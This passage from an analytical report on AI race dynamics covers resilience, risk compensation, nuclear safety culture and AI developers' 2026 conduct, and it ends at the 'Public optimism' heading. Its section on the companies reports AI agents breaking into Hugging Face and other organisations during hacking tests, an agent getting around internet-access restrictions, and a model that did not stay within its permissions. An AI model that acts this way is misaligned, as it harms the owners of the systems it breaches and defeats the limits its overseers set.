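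In the second future, the winner has accumulated 25 by the time the runner-up begins. The runner-up then gains 4.75 a year more than the winner, so it catches up in about 5.3 years. In the first future, the runner-up has to make up 400 at 1 a year, which takes 400 years. A small advantage in resilience is therefore decisive only if accidents use up nearly all of AI's benefits. Jackson thinks resilience matters less when accidents do little damage, and that the first future is likely the best case, since incidents so far have done fairly little.

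A lasting advantage for the first mover would undo the result. If winning the sprint permanently raised the winner's benefit from 100 to 105, its yearly net benefit would be 10, and the runner-up would never catch up. Jackson doubts that winners can keep such an advantage, because others have strong incentives to get the technology. Late adopters can also learn from the winner's mistakes without having paid for the sprint. If the winner in the second future still owed 10 in development costs, the runner-up would draw level in about 3.2 years. These points are reasonable for ordinary technologies, but they don't help much if the winner can use its AI to stop anyone else from catching up.

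Investors may also be unwilling to wait for the long-term gains from resilience. Suppose the two countries in the second future are companies whose yearly net gains continue forever. If investors discount future income by more than about 14% a year, being the fragile winner is worth more today than being the resilient runner-up. Many investors in risky technology want a higher return than that. A government with a longer horizon might prefer to be the resilient runner-up, but the companies it depends on could keep racing. A more resilient power grid helps all of a country's AI companies, so it gives none of them an edge over its domestic rivals.

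Harm that crosses borders makes resilience more valuable and the runner-up's position worse. Suppose the winner's incidents set the runner-up back by 2 a year while it waits for the technology. The runner-up then begins the marathon 10 further behind and, in the second future, takes about 7.4 years to catch up instead of 5.3. Jackson expects such spillovers in the worst two futures and possibly in the second. Countries that never joined the sprint could then suffer the damage without the benefits, and he recommends that they build resilience, partly as insurance.

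Jackson's calculation also leaves out risk compensation, because the runner-up's costs never change. If each of its incidents costs 5% less but it has about 5.3% more of them, it loses that advantage. His argument is compatible with the illustrative model, since he shows what a country could gain by becoming more resilient while staying as careful as before, whereas in the model resilience gives it a reason to be less careful. Research on how people and governments respond to protection would help show which applies.

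### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

A country might also race because it fears what a rival would do with advanced AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller regard this fear as a danger in itself, because the United States and its rivals may race without restraint if they expect that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. Their proposed strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and prepare to counter military uses of AI by an adversary.

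Frelinger and Mueller present this as a way to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open afterwards, not as a plan to win the race or slow it down. But if fear of a rival's permanent advantage drives the race, a country that could withstand the rival's breakthrough would have less need to reach it first. This is an inference from their argument, and it could fail if companies were racing mainly for profit.

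The race models help reconcile this with the warnings about risk compensation. Preparing to survive a rival's success lowers enmity (*e*), the harm from losing, while preparing to survive an accident raises *d*, the value of a world that has had one. In the modified 2013 race, raising *d* to 0.4 lowered the safety of five teams from 0.4 to 0.24. If the same programme also reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.3, safety would return to 0.4. Reducing enmity by that amount without raising *d* would increase safety to about 0.67 and cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 33%.

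A country's resilience can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it does more to reduce the harm from accidents or the harm from losing the race. Backup generators in hospitals mostly limit the harm from accidents, while protecting communications so that a rival's AI can't cut off the army mostly limits the harm from losing. Better network security probably does some of each.

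Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, develops a similar idea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He is responding to mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal in which states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to dominance. He thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to act, so each might attack out of suspicion. His alternative combines promises of restraint, better intelligence about rivals' progress, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience.

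Mazarr compares resilience to the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. He argues that peace held because neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. He hopes that dispersed data centres and well-defended networks would give each side similar confidence that it could survive a breakthrough by the other. His plan also requires America to avoid falling decisively behind, so even on his account resilience replaces only part of the race.

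All of this depends on how large and lasting the first mover's advantage would be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would give rivals time to respond. By contrast, *the free world must prevail* says superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". If that is right and the advantage lasts, hardened networks might delay a defeat without preventing it, and *e* would stay high. Mazarr accepts that his analysis could change if a single threshold appeared that made one side fear strategic defeat. Leaders would also have to believe that their country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, or they would keep racing even if it could.

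These strategies work less well against harm that crosses borders. Strong American defences would reduce the damage to America from an engineered pathogen or an out-of-control AI, but a country with few hospitals could still suffer the full effect. A rival might also read the defences as preparation for an attack, which was one worry about civil defence during the Cold War.

Shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate, and resilience may weaken that reason. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled competition between the United States and China as a series of games and found that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for the two to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, perpetual racing is sustained when the risk of disaster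 is low and ruled out when it is high. If the United States and China each become confident of surviving a disaster, they may see less reason to agree on limits, even though the countries with the weakest defences would need those limits as much as before.

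## Whether people and states take more risk when better protected

In the race models, protection could make an AI developer less careful, but only data can show whether people behave that way. Researchers have looked for risk compensation among drivers, homeowners near rivers, banks and nuclear powers, though the evidence on nuclear powers is much weaker. Most researchers accept that it can happen, but they disagree about how much of the benefit of protection it cancels and who suffers from the extra risk.

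### How much extra risk cancels a protection

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) reports that accidents on American roads in the 1980s and 1990s killed about 35,000 people a year inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers who have an accident.

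Suppose everyone went from never wearing a seat belt to always wearing one, that belts halved occupant deaths per accident, and that drivers then felt safer and had more accidents.

| Rise in accidents | Deaths inside vehicles | Deaths outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before belts | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| None | 17,500 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 6,000 | 27,000 |
| 78% | About 31,100 | About 8,900 | 40,000 |
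| 100% | 35,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |

If accidents rose by 20%, seat belts would still save 13,000 lives a year, so the offsetting would be partial. Accidents would have to rise by 78% for full offsetting, where total deaths don't fall at all. Any increase in accidents leaves pedestrians worse off, because seat belts don't protect them.

### Drivers

From 1966 the American government required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and found that they had saved few lives, if any. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

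Later studies mostly found less offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used time-series data and found some offsetting, but the safety devices' benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more pedestrian deaths.

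Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. In Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he still maintains that every regulation causes some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only the amount.

Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because American states adopted them at different times from December 1984. Cohen and Einav collected data on belt use and traffic deaths for the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Places where more people wore belts had more deaths both inside and outside vehicles, which seemed to support Peltzman, but people are also more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. So Cohen and Einav followed each state over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. A law raised use by about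 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 if they couldn't.

Measured this way, a 10% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside vehicles by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. A rough calculation from the study's figures puts the effect on deaths outside vehicles between a decrease of about 2.8% and an increase of 2%. A 2% increase would mean about 100 extra deaths a year, compared with roughly 460 lives saved inside vehicles. Extra deaths outside vehicles may therefore have offset some of the lives saved, but it is very unlikely that they offset all of them.

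Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9%. Most of their analyses showed no effect on deaths outside vehicles, but in three of the four that gave populous states more weight, a switch to stricter enforcement was associated with more of these deaths. Protecting drivers may therefore have put bystanders at greater risk, though the evidence for this depends on how the states are weighted.

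### Building behind levees

Levees, the embankments that keep rivers off the land behind them, may attract people to places that can still flood. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared housebuilding in areas that gained a levee with areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of building by more than 50%, an effect that shrank with time but lasted for decades.

*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined a national database of levees with decades of land-cover maps of the United States. Urban expansion on protected land sped up by 62% after a levee was built, but it also sped up by 29% in the surrounding counties, so part of the growth would probably have happened anyway. Relative to the surrounding county, expansion on protected land sped up by about a quarter.

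Levees can still reduce risk despite this extra building. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 houses, a flood damages every house in 2% of years, an average of 20 houses a year. A levee stops all but the largest floods, which come in 0.5% of years, so the average falls to 5. If the town then grows by half, the average rises to 7.5, and the levee keeps five-sixths of its benefit. But the largest floods now damage 1,500 houses instead of 1,000. That increase matters a great deal to a country worried about catastrophe, even though average losses have fallen.

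A sense of safety may not be the main reason people build in flood-prone places. Lin, McDermott and Michaels studied the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where net new construction from 1990 to 2010 was about as high in places prone to flooding and sea level rise as in safer ones. Within densely built areas, it was higher in the places at risk. They doubt that moral hazard (taking risks because someone else will bear the cost) or ignorance can explain this alone, and think people accept the danger to live near a city.

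*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies of levees and other protection against water-related hazards. Nearly 70% reported conclusive evidence that protection had raised risk in some way, and about 5% reported that the effect was absent or had been mitigated. The paper treats the majority result with caution. About 43% of the studies had looked only at exposure, such as the number of buildings, and the paper argues that this can't establish whether protection raised risk without evidence on how people see the risk and how well they could cope. Researchers may also be more likely to choose places where they already suspect a problem.

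People can take more risk when they expect to be protected later. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) models a government that builds levees over several decades. If the government can't commit to a long-term plan, people move to the flood plain expecting the government to protect them later, and once they live there, it does. In the simulation, this brought three to four times as many people onto the flood plain as when the government could commit. In the observed data, house prices rose behind levees, but population density rose or fell depending on the method of analysis.

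Rules on building can restrain the levee effect. Ding and colleagues found that the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they credit to laws limiting development on flood plains. The timing fits that explanation, but American cities also changed in other ways during those years.

### Banks with insured deposits

Deposit insurance repays customers when their bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. Such a rush can ruin a sound bank. But insured customers also have less reason to care what the bank does with their money.

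Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 5 comes from its owners and 95 from depositors. Safe loans return 102, which leaves the owners 7. Risky loans return either 120 or 80 with equal chance, an average of 100. Without insurance, depositors who knew the loans were risky would demand a promise of 110, since they would receive only 80 half the time. The owners would then get 10 or nothing, an average of 5, so they would do better with safe loans. With insurance, depositors accept a promise of 95 because they are repaid even if the loans go bad. Risky loans then give the owners 25 or nothing, an average of 12.5, which is more than they get from safe loans. When the risky loans go bad, the insurer pays depositors the remaining 15.

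| | Owners' average from safe loans | Owners' average from risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, owners put in 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Insurance, owners put in 5 | 7 | 12.5 |
| Insurance, owners put in 20 | 22 | 20 |

Insurance makes the worse loans more profitable for the owners. A regulator can undo this by requiring the owners to put in 20, as the last row shows. They then bear the whole loss when the risky loans fail, so they choose the safe ones again.

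Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2000; journal version 2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, especially where institutions were weak and governments had stopped controlling interest rates. Generous coverage made the effect stronger. Fragile banks may themselves lead a government to introduce insurance, so comparing countries can overstate the harm. Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, modelled the international influences that led countries to adopt deposit insurance, and still concluded that more generous insurance made banks' assets riskier.

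Deposit insurance does help in a crisis. The World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* describes a later study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Deniz Anginer and Min Zhu of 4,109 banks in 96 countries. Banks in countries with generous deposit insurance were riskier from 2004 to 2006 but safer during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The harm in the calm years was larger, so the overall effect was negative. That result depends heavily on the years chosen, however, because the study compares three calm years with three bad ones.

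Good supervision reduced the harm from deposit insurance in calm years and increased its benefit in the crisis. The measure of supervision was whether supervisors had the power to step in early, for example by replacing a bank's managers. The finding helps explain why weak institutions mattered in the earlier study, since supervisors have to watch a bank once its depositors stop doing so.

### Learning about solar geoengineering

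Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. Resilience to AI-enabled catastrophe raises a similar question, because it too would limit the damage without removing its cause.

In an experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, more than 650 people in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about a geoengineering technique spent more than those who hadn't, apparently because it alarmed them. In an American sample, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that presenting geoengineering as a major solution made people worry less about climate change and support emissions cuts less. Presenting it as a minor solution was the least likely to have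 this effect.

An economic game by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) shows that fear of risk compensation can itself do harm. Players in the role of citizens kept contributing to prevent a simulated climate disaster even when geoengineering was available. But the players acting as policymakers expected the citizens to stop, so the policymakers declined to use geoengineering, and everyone did worse. A government could make the same mistake if it neglected hospital backups for fear that they would make AI developers more reckless.

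These experiments measure what members of the public do shortly after reading a description of a technology. An oil company or a finance ministry has more to gain than the public from delaying emissions cuts, and might use geoengineering to justify the delay even if voters never changed their minds.

### Shelters and nuclear war

During the Cold War, critics of civil defence argued that a government that expected most of its citizens to survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. A rival might also see a large shelter programme as preparation for an attack and strike first. But Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a country able to evacuate and shelter its people could make more believable threats, which would deter serious provocations.

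Both sides were relying on the same effect: when war becomes more bearable for a country, its threats become more believable, and its leaders might take more chances. The argument that shelters save lives doesn't depend on any effect on decisions, because shelters can protect people from fallout even if military leaders ignore them. In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that civil defence could not replace the ability to retaliate, and recommended it as insurance in case an enemy miscalculated.

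There is little historical evidence that shelters changed what leaders did, but the shelters were too inadequate to make this a good test. Edward Geist's *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), which draws on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, concludes that both superpowers mostly failed to build effective protection. He traces their policies to struggles between institutions more than to strategy. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy asked his civil defence chief about evacuating people within range of the missiles before a possible invasion of Cuba, and learned that little could be done in time. He settled the crisis without invading, but he had many other reasons to avoid a war.

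Switzerland built shelters for its whole population under a law of 1963 and didn't become noticeably more aggressive. But it was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so it had few chances to act recklessly.

### Where AI developers fit

AI developers most resemble banks with insured deposits, because their shareholders keep the profits if nothing goes wrong but can generally lose no more than they invested, even if the company's model shuts down many hospitals. A careless driver, by contrast, may die in a crash, which could be one reason that seat belts changed driving so little.

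It therefore matters whom a policy protects. Suppose an accident causes 1,000 in damage, of which the developer would have to pay 50. A public programme that halves the damage saves the developer 25 and everyone else 475. A law that shields the developer from all claims saves it 50 and leaves everyone else to bear the full 1,000. The shield weakens the developer's reasons for caution twice as much as the programme does, without reducing the damage. A promise to rescue any AI company that fails would have much the same fault. As with the levees, a company might also count on a rescue that no government had promised.

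Protecting bystanders is safer than protecting risk-takers, but it can still encourage risk. Deposit insurance protects depositors and gives a failed bank's owners nothing, yet banks took more risk because depositors had less reason to restrain them. Customers and voters may restrain AI companies in a similar way. If a company delays a launch mainly because it fears a public outcry, that pressure might weaken when people trust their hospitals and banks to cope. The banking studies suggest that supervision could replace this pressure, for instance by requiring safety tests or making the company hold enough money to pay for the damage it might cause. In the illustrative model of safety and resilience, a fixed safety rule had the same effect.

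Greater risk-taking is probably least likely to offset the benefits of protection in the many countries without frontier AI developers. Companies in the United States or China are unlikely to skip a test because clinics in Kenya have bought generators, so Kenya would keep nearly all of the benefit. The United States and China have more reason to worry, because each also decides how strictly to regulate its own developers. A government that feels well protected may regulate them less strictly, just as a town may allow more building behind a new levee.

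These studies apply to AI developers only by analogy, since none of them observed AI developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a related question with human players, but a direct test would keep each player's own risk the same and vary how well other people could recover from an accident. Companies' internal records would be even better evidence if they showed whether managers had ever shortened a safety test because they expected the public to cope.

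## Safety culture under competitive pressure, in companies and countries

The fullest records of how managers weigh safety against output come from nuclear power, because investigators examined them after the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In both cases, people in the industry had not acted on warnings they received years earlier, and many nearby residents learned of the danger late. Safety culture affects resilience because a town with buses, shelters and doctors ready may not use them if nobody tells residents that anything is wrong.

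### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl had an emergency stop that could briefly raise its power. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, and the stop button sent them down into the core. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a graphite section hanging beneath them. Water also absorbs neutrons, so when a fully raised rod began to descend and its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the reaction there sped up before the rod could slow it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Under the conditions on the night of the accident, extra power made more steam, which raised the power further.

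Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the rod problem in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the chief designer told the other plants with this type of reactor and said he would correct the design, but made no changes. People in the industry apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A Leningrad reactor of the same type had also had an accident in 1975, but Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had caused it because the organisations running the plants did not share such information.

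Chernobyl was built under pressure from a state plan rather than a commercial rival. The plan, approved in 1966, was to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977. The plant's design papers compared three types of reactor and rated the type eventually built as the worst on engineering and economic grounds. Ministries chose a gas-cooled design in 1968, but switched to the worst-rated type the next year because its equipment was easier to get. The regulator was too weak to resist demands for production.

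Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking a series of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers found this plausible at the time but revised their view six years later. Some of the rules had never existed. For example, no rule prohibited running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts. The advisers still faulted the operators for continuing at 200 megawatts when they couldn't reach the power level their test required. But a Soviet commission found the staff no better and no worse than those at other plants, and different operators would have had the same flawed control rods.

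The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), written by the advisers who had coined the term, says that safety must if necessary come before production and project schedules. The advisers expected every manager who read this to reply, "But this is what we do already", so they looked for visible signs, such as whether a company's safety reviewers report to senior management and whether staff have enough time to work without rushing. A postponed launch would be a comparable sign in an AI company.

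Secrecy made the accident worse for the public. National Geographic reports that the nearby city of Pripyat was not evacuated until about 36 hours after the disaster began. The first sign to reach other countries was radioactive contamination in Sweden; the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* includes an analysis of it. According to CBS News' *Almanac*, the Soviet government at first denied the accident and publicly confirmed it on 28 April, only after Sweden had announced the rise in radiation.

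The Soviet Union had plenty of coping capacity. Once officials gave the order, more than a thousand buses emptied Pripyat within hours. But people lacked information, and its value fell quickly. Much of the early danger came from milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Suppose a child drinks the same amount of milk each day and only this decay reduces the contamination. A warning on the first day prevents almost the whole dose, one after eight days prevents half, and one after 24 days prevents only an eighth. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or teenagers, and it links a substantial share to contaminated milk.

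### Fukushima

Japan in 2011 was a rich democracy with a free press, but its nuclear industry had some of the same habits. On 11 March a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. In its 2012 report, an independent commission set up by parliament and led by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

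The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, and didn't order any. After the attacks of September 2001, American authorities had required American plants to prepare for such emergencies. The commission thought similar preparations might have prevented the accident, but the regulator never passed the American measures on to TEPCO. The company tended to see new safety rules as a threat to running its reactors and to its position in lawsuits.

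People near the plant also learned of this accident late, though the delay was hours rather than days. On the first evening, when the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave, only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident. Most people within ten kilometres learned of it from the evacuation order early the next morning, more than twelve hours after TEPCO notified the government of an emergency. Officials also failed to publish forecasts of where the radiation would spread, and some families fled to places where radiation levels were higher.

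Kurokawa's preface to the English edition described the disaster as "made in Japan" and blamed national habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that this excused the particular people who had ignored the warnings. The Onagawa plant supports the critics. It was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave of about 13 metres, but another Japanese company had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Anyone who wants to predict accidents from a country's culture has to explain why two companies in the same country prepared so differently for the same hazard.

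### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not include that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

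There is a reasonable case for the change, because if the most careful developer pauses and the others don't, someone less careful will soon have the most capable model and the pause will have achieved little. But such a rule fails when developers are close together, which is when it is most needed. If three companies adopt it, each regards three months as a significant lead, and they are one month apart, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. In the 2013 race model, the leader likewise chose less safety as its lead shrank. The new version also gives rivals less assurance than the old promise did that they can slow down without Anthropic overtaking them.

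OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its training in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a July test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

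OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released a new model. OpenAI therefore lost some time to a close rival by pausing, which a company that cared only about the race would have avoided. But the pause was short, and it followed an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI had to reassure customers and governments as well as fix its controls, so the pause can't show how much it would have given up for a danger that only its own staff knew about.

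The September pause was broader and had no announced end. OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Accounts of the cause differ. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), pointed to an agent that got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to incidents in the summer.

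A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) provided the strongest evidence of restraint. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The company gave up the launch because of its own test results, which is close to what the nuclear advisers asked for. Google announced its own new model two days after the report, though with restricted initial access.

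Outside pressure may still explain part of the decision. A US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in early September, and another accident after a rushed launch would have been very damaging. Fear of regulators and real concern for safety can produce the same decision, and outsiders can't easily tell which was at work. The difference matters to the public mainly because outside attention fades. The designer of the Chernobyl reactor also promised to act when the news from Ignalina was fresh, but did not follow through.

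Anthropic was more cautious than its revised policy required. After disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations, it halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A written pledge is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, since the company may do more or less than it pledged. In each of these cases, though, the restraint came after models had got into systems they shouldn't have, so none of them shows a leading developer stopping for a danger that hadn't yet produced an incident.

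In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Embedded evaluators probably delay a company very little, whereas slowing down puts it at a serious disadvantage if rivals don't follow. The two companies' promises are therefore roughly what the race models would lead us to expect.

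Other developers may not follow. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although he also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). An agreement among competitors to delay products could also raise antitrust problems unless the government approved it.

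Independent ratings of developers' practices are low overall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had experts grade eight companies for the AI Safety Index it published in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud, also Chinese, received a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

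These grades predate the events of 2026, and they favour companies that publish a lot about their own practices, so a careful company that says little would score badly. Still, the gap between the best and worst American companies was larger than the gap between the worst American companies and the Chinese ones. As with Onagawa and Fukushima, a company's country is not enough to predict how careful it will be.

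### Whether an AI catastrophe is most likely to begin in China

In "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that China is at particular risk of an AI catastrophe. Their argument has four premises: China is in a hurry, its government mismanages crises, it censors news of accidents, and its public is unusually optimistic about AI. They compare China today with the Soviet Union before Chernobyl. A 2024 CNAS primer by Drexel and Withers repeats the claim more briefly.

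The premises don't all support the same conclusion, because haste makes accidents more likely, while mismanagement mostly makes them worse once they start. Suppose American developers have ten serious accidents over some period, each with a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe, while Chinese developers have five, each with a 6% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 for the United States and 0.3 for China, despite China having half as many accidents. Drexel and Withers's definition of a catastrophe also favours their claim, because it accounts for mismanagement.

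#### Haste

China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger in a contest between great powers often accepts more risk than the incumbent. The race models and the experiment on falling behind partly support this, though in one model a competitor that is far behind and has almost no chance of winning gives up. Their examples are mostly older and have little to do with AI. They include the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward and a rocket that crashed into a Chinese town in 1996, during a rush to enter the satellite launch business.

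Recent evidence does show Chinese developers moving fast. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a later CNAS study, describes a series of model releases by Chinese developers in the weeks around the Lunar New Year. In March, OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents, became popular in China, and every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days. At least seven Chinese developers now make advanced models and release them with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This removes one of the main responses to an accident, because a developer can't withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop its own agents in July.

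American companies also move fast, as the September releases showed, and some publish open models too. The most capable models of 2026 were American. Drexel and Kelley acknowledged in 2023 that China lagged in the most sophisticated systems, but argued that its engineers could steal or copy foreign models and remove their safety features. A copied model can be dangerous, but if the worst accidents come from abilities that nobody has seen before, the leading country will encounter them first, whatever its attitude to risk.

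#### Crisis mismanagement

Drexel and Kelley's best example is the SARS outbreak of 2002, which they say the Chinese government covered up for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up. But when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, officials did not acknowledge that it could spread between people until 20 January, by which time seven million people had left the city. Local officials have a reason to hide bad news, because reporting it can end their careers.

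A list of disasters is weak evidence without a comparison, and the United States would have a long list too, from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Drexel and Kelley don't compare accident rates. They also say that public scandals in China rarely lead to serious reform, and give the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou as an example. Forty people died, and officials buried part of the wreckage. But the government also reduced train speeds, and the network has since become several times larger without another collision on that scale.

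China's coal mines are an even larger counterexample. By the official count, almost 7,000 people died in them in 2002 and fewer than 250 in 2020, while output more than doubled. Mine owners have hidden deaths, so the true fall may be smaller, but they would have to be hiding thousands a year to explain all of it. The Chinese state seems able to learn from accidents that its leaders decide are important, even if the public hears little about them.

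Nobody knows how this would work for AI, because China has not had an AI crisis. The central government could probably order a company to shut down a model faster than the US government could. Delay is more likely earlier, while a local official or a manager decides whether to report the problem. That delay lasted weeks in Wuhan, and an AI agent spreading through a network could do most of its damage in hours. The 2025 emergency plan has no procedure for AI that would shorten the delay.

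#### Censorship of accidents

This premise has the most support. Drexel and Kelley describe "disaster amnesia", in which people can't demand safer practices because they never learn what went wrong. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection. The government harassed and detained doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID-19.

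In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In October, employees who had recently left AI companies appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks. Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees who report serious dangers at AI companies. Public warnings and legal protections give the public another way to hear about a problem if managers keep quiet, though they don't make American companies careful.

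A government can know about accidents that are kept from the public. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Remler notes that the Chinese internet regulator also keeps a central register of AI products offered to the public, and that developers must pass a security assessment before releasing one. Officials in Beijing may therefore know more about the AI systems in use than officials in Washington do. Remler sees the register and the assessment as tools of political control, because the rules require AI to reflect "socialist core values" and a 2025 framework lists challenges to the social order among its safety risks.

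He is probably right about much of their purpose. A test for forbidden political opinions can't show whether an agent will break into a hospital's computer systems. But officials could use the same register to find every product built on a faulty model. The larger problem for resilience is that hospitals, banks and other countries can't prepare for a failure that only the regulator knows about. California has a milder form of this problem because companies report critical safety incidents to a state office that doesn't publish the individual reports.

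#### Public optimism

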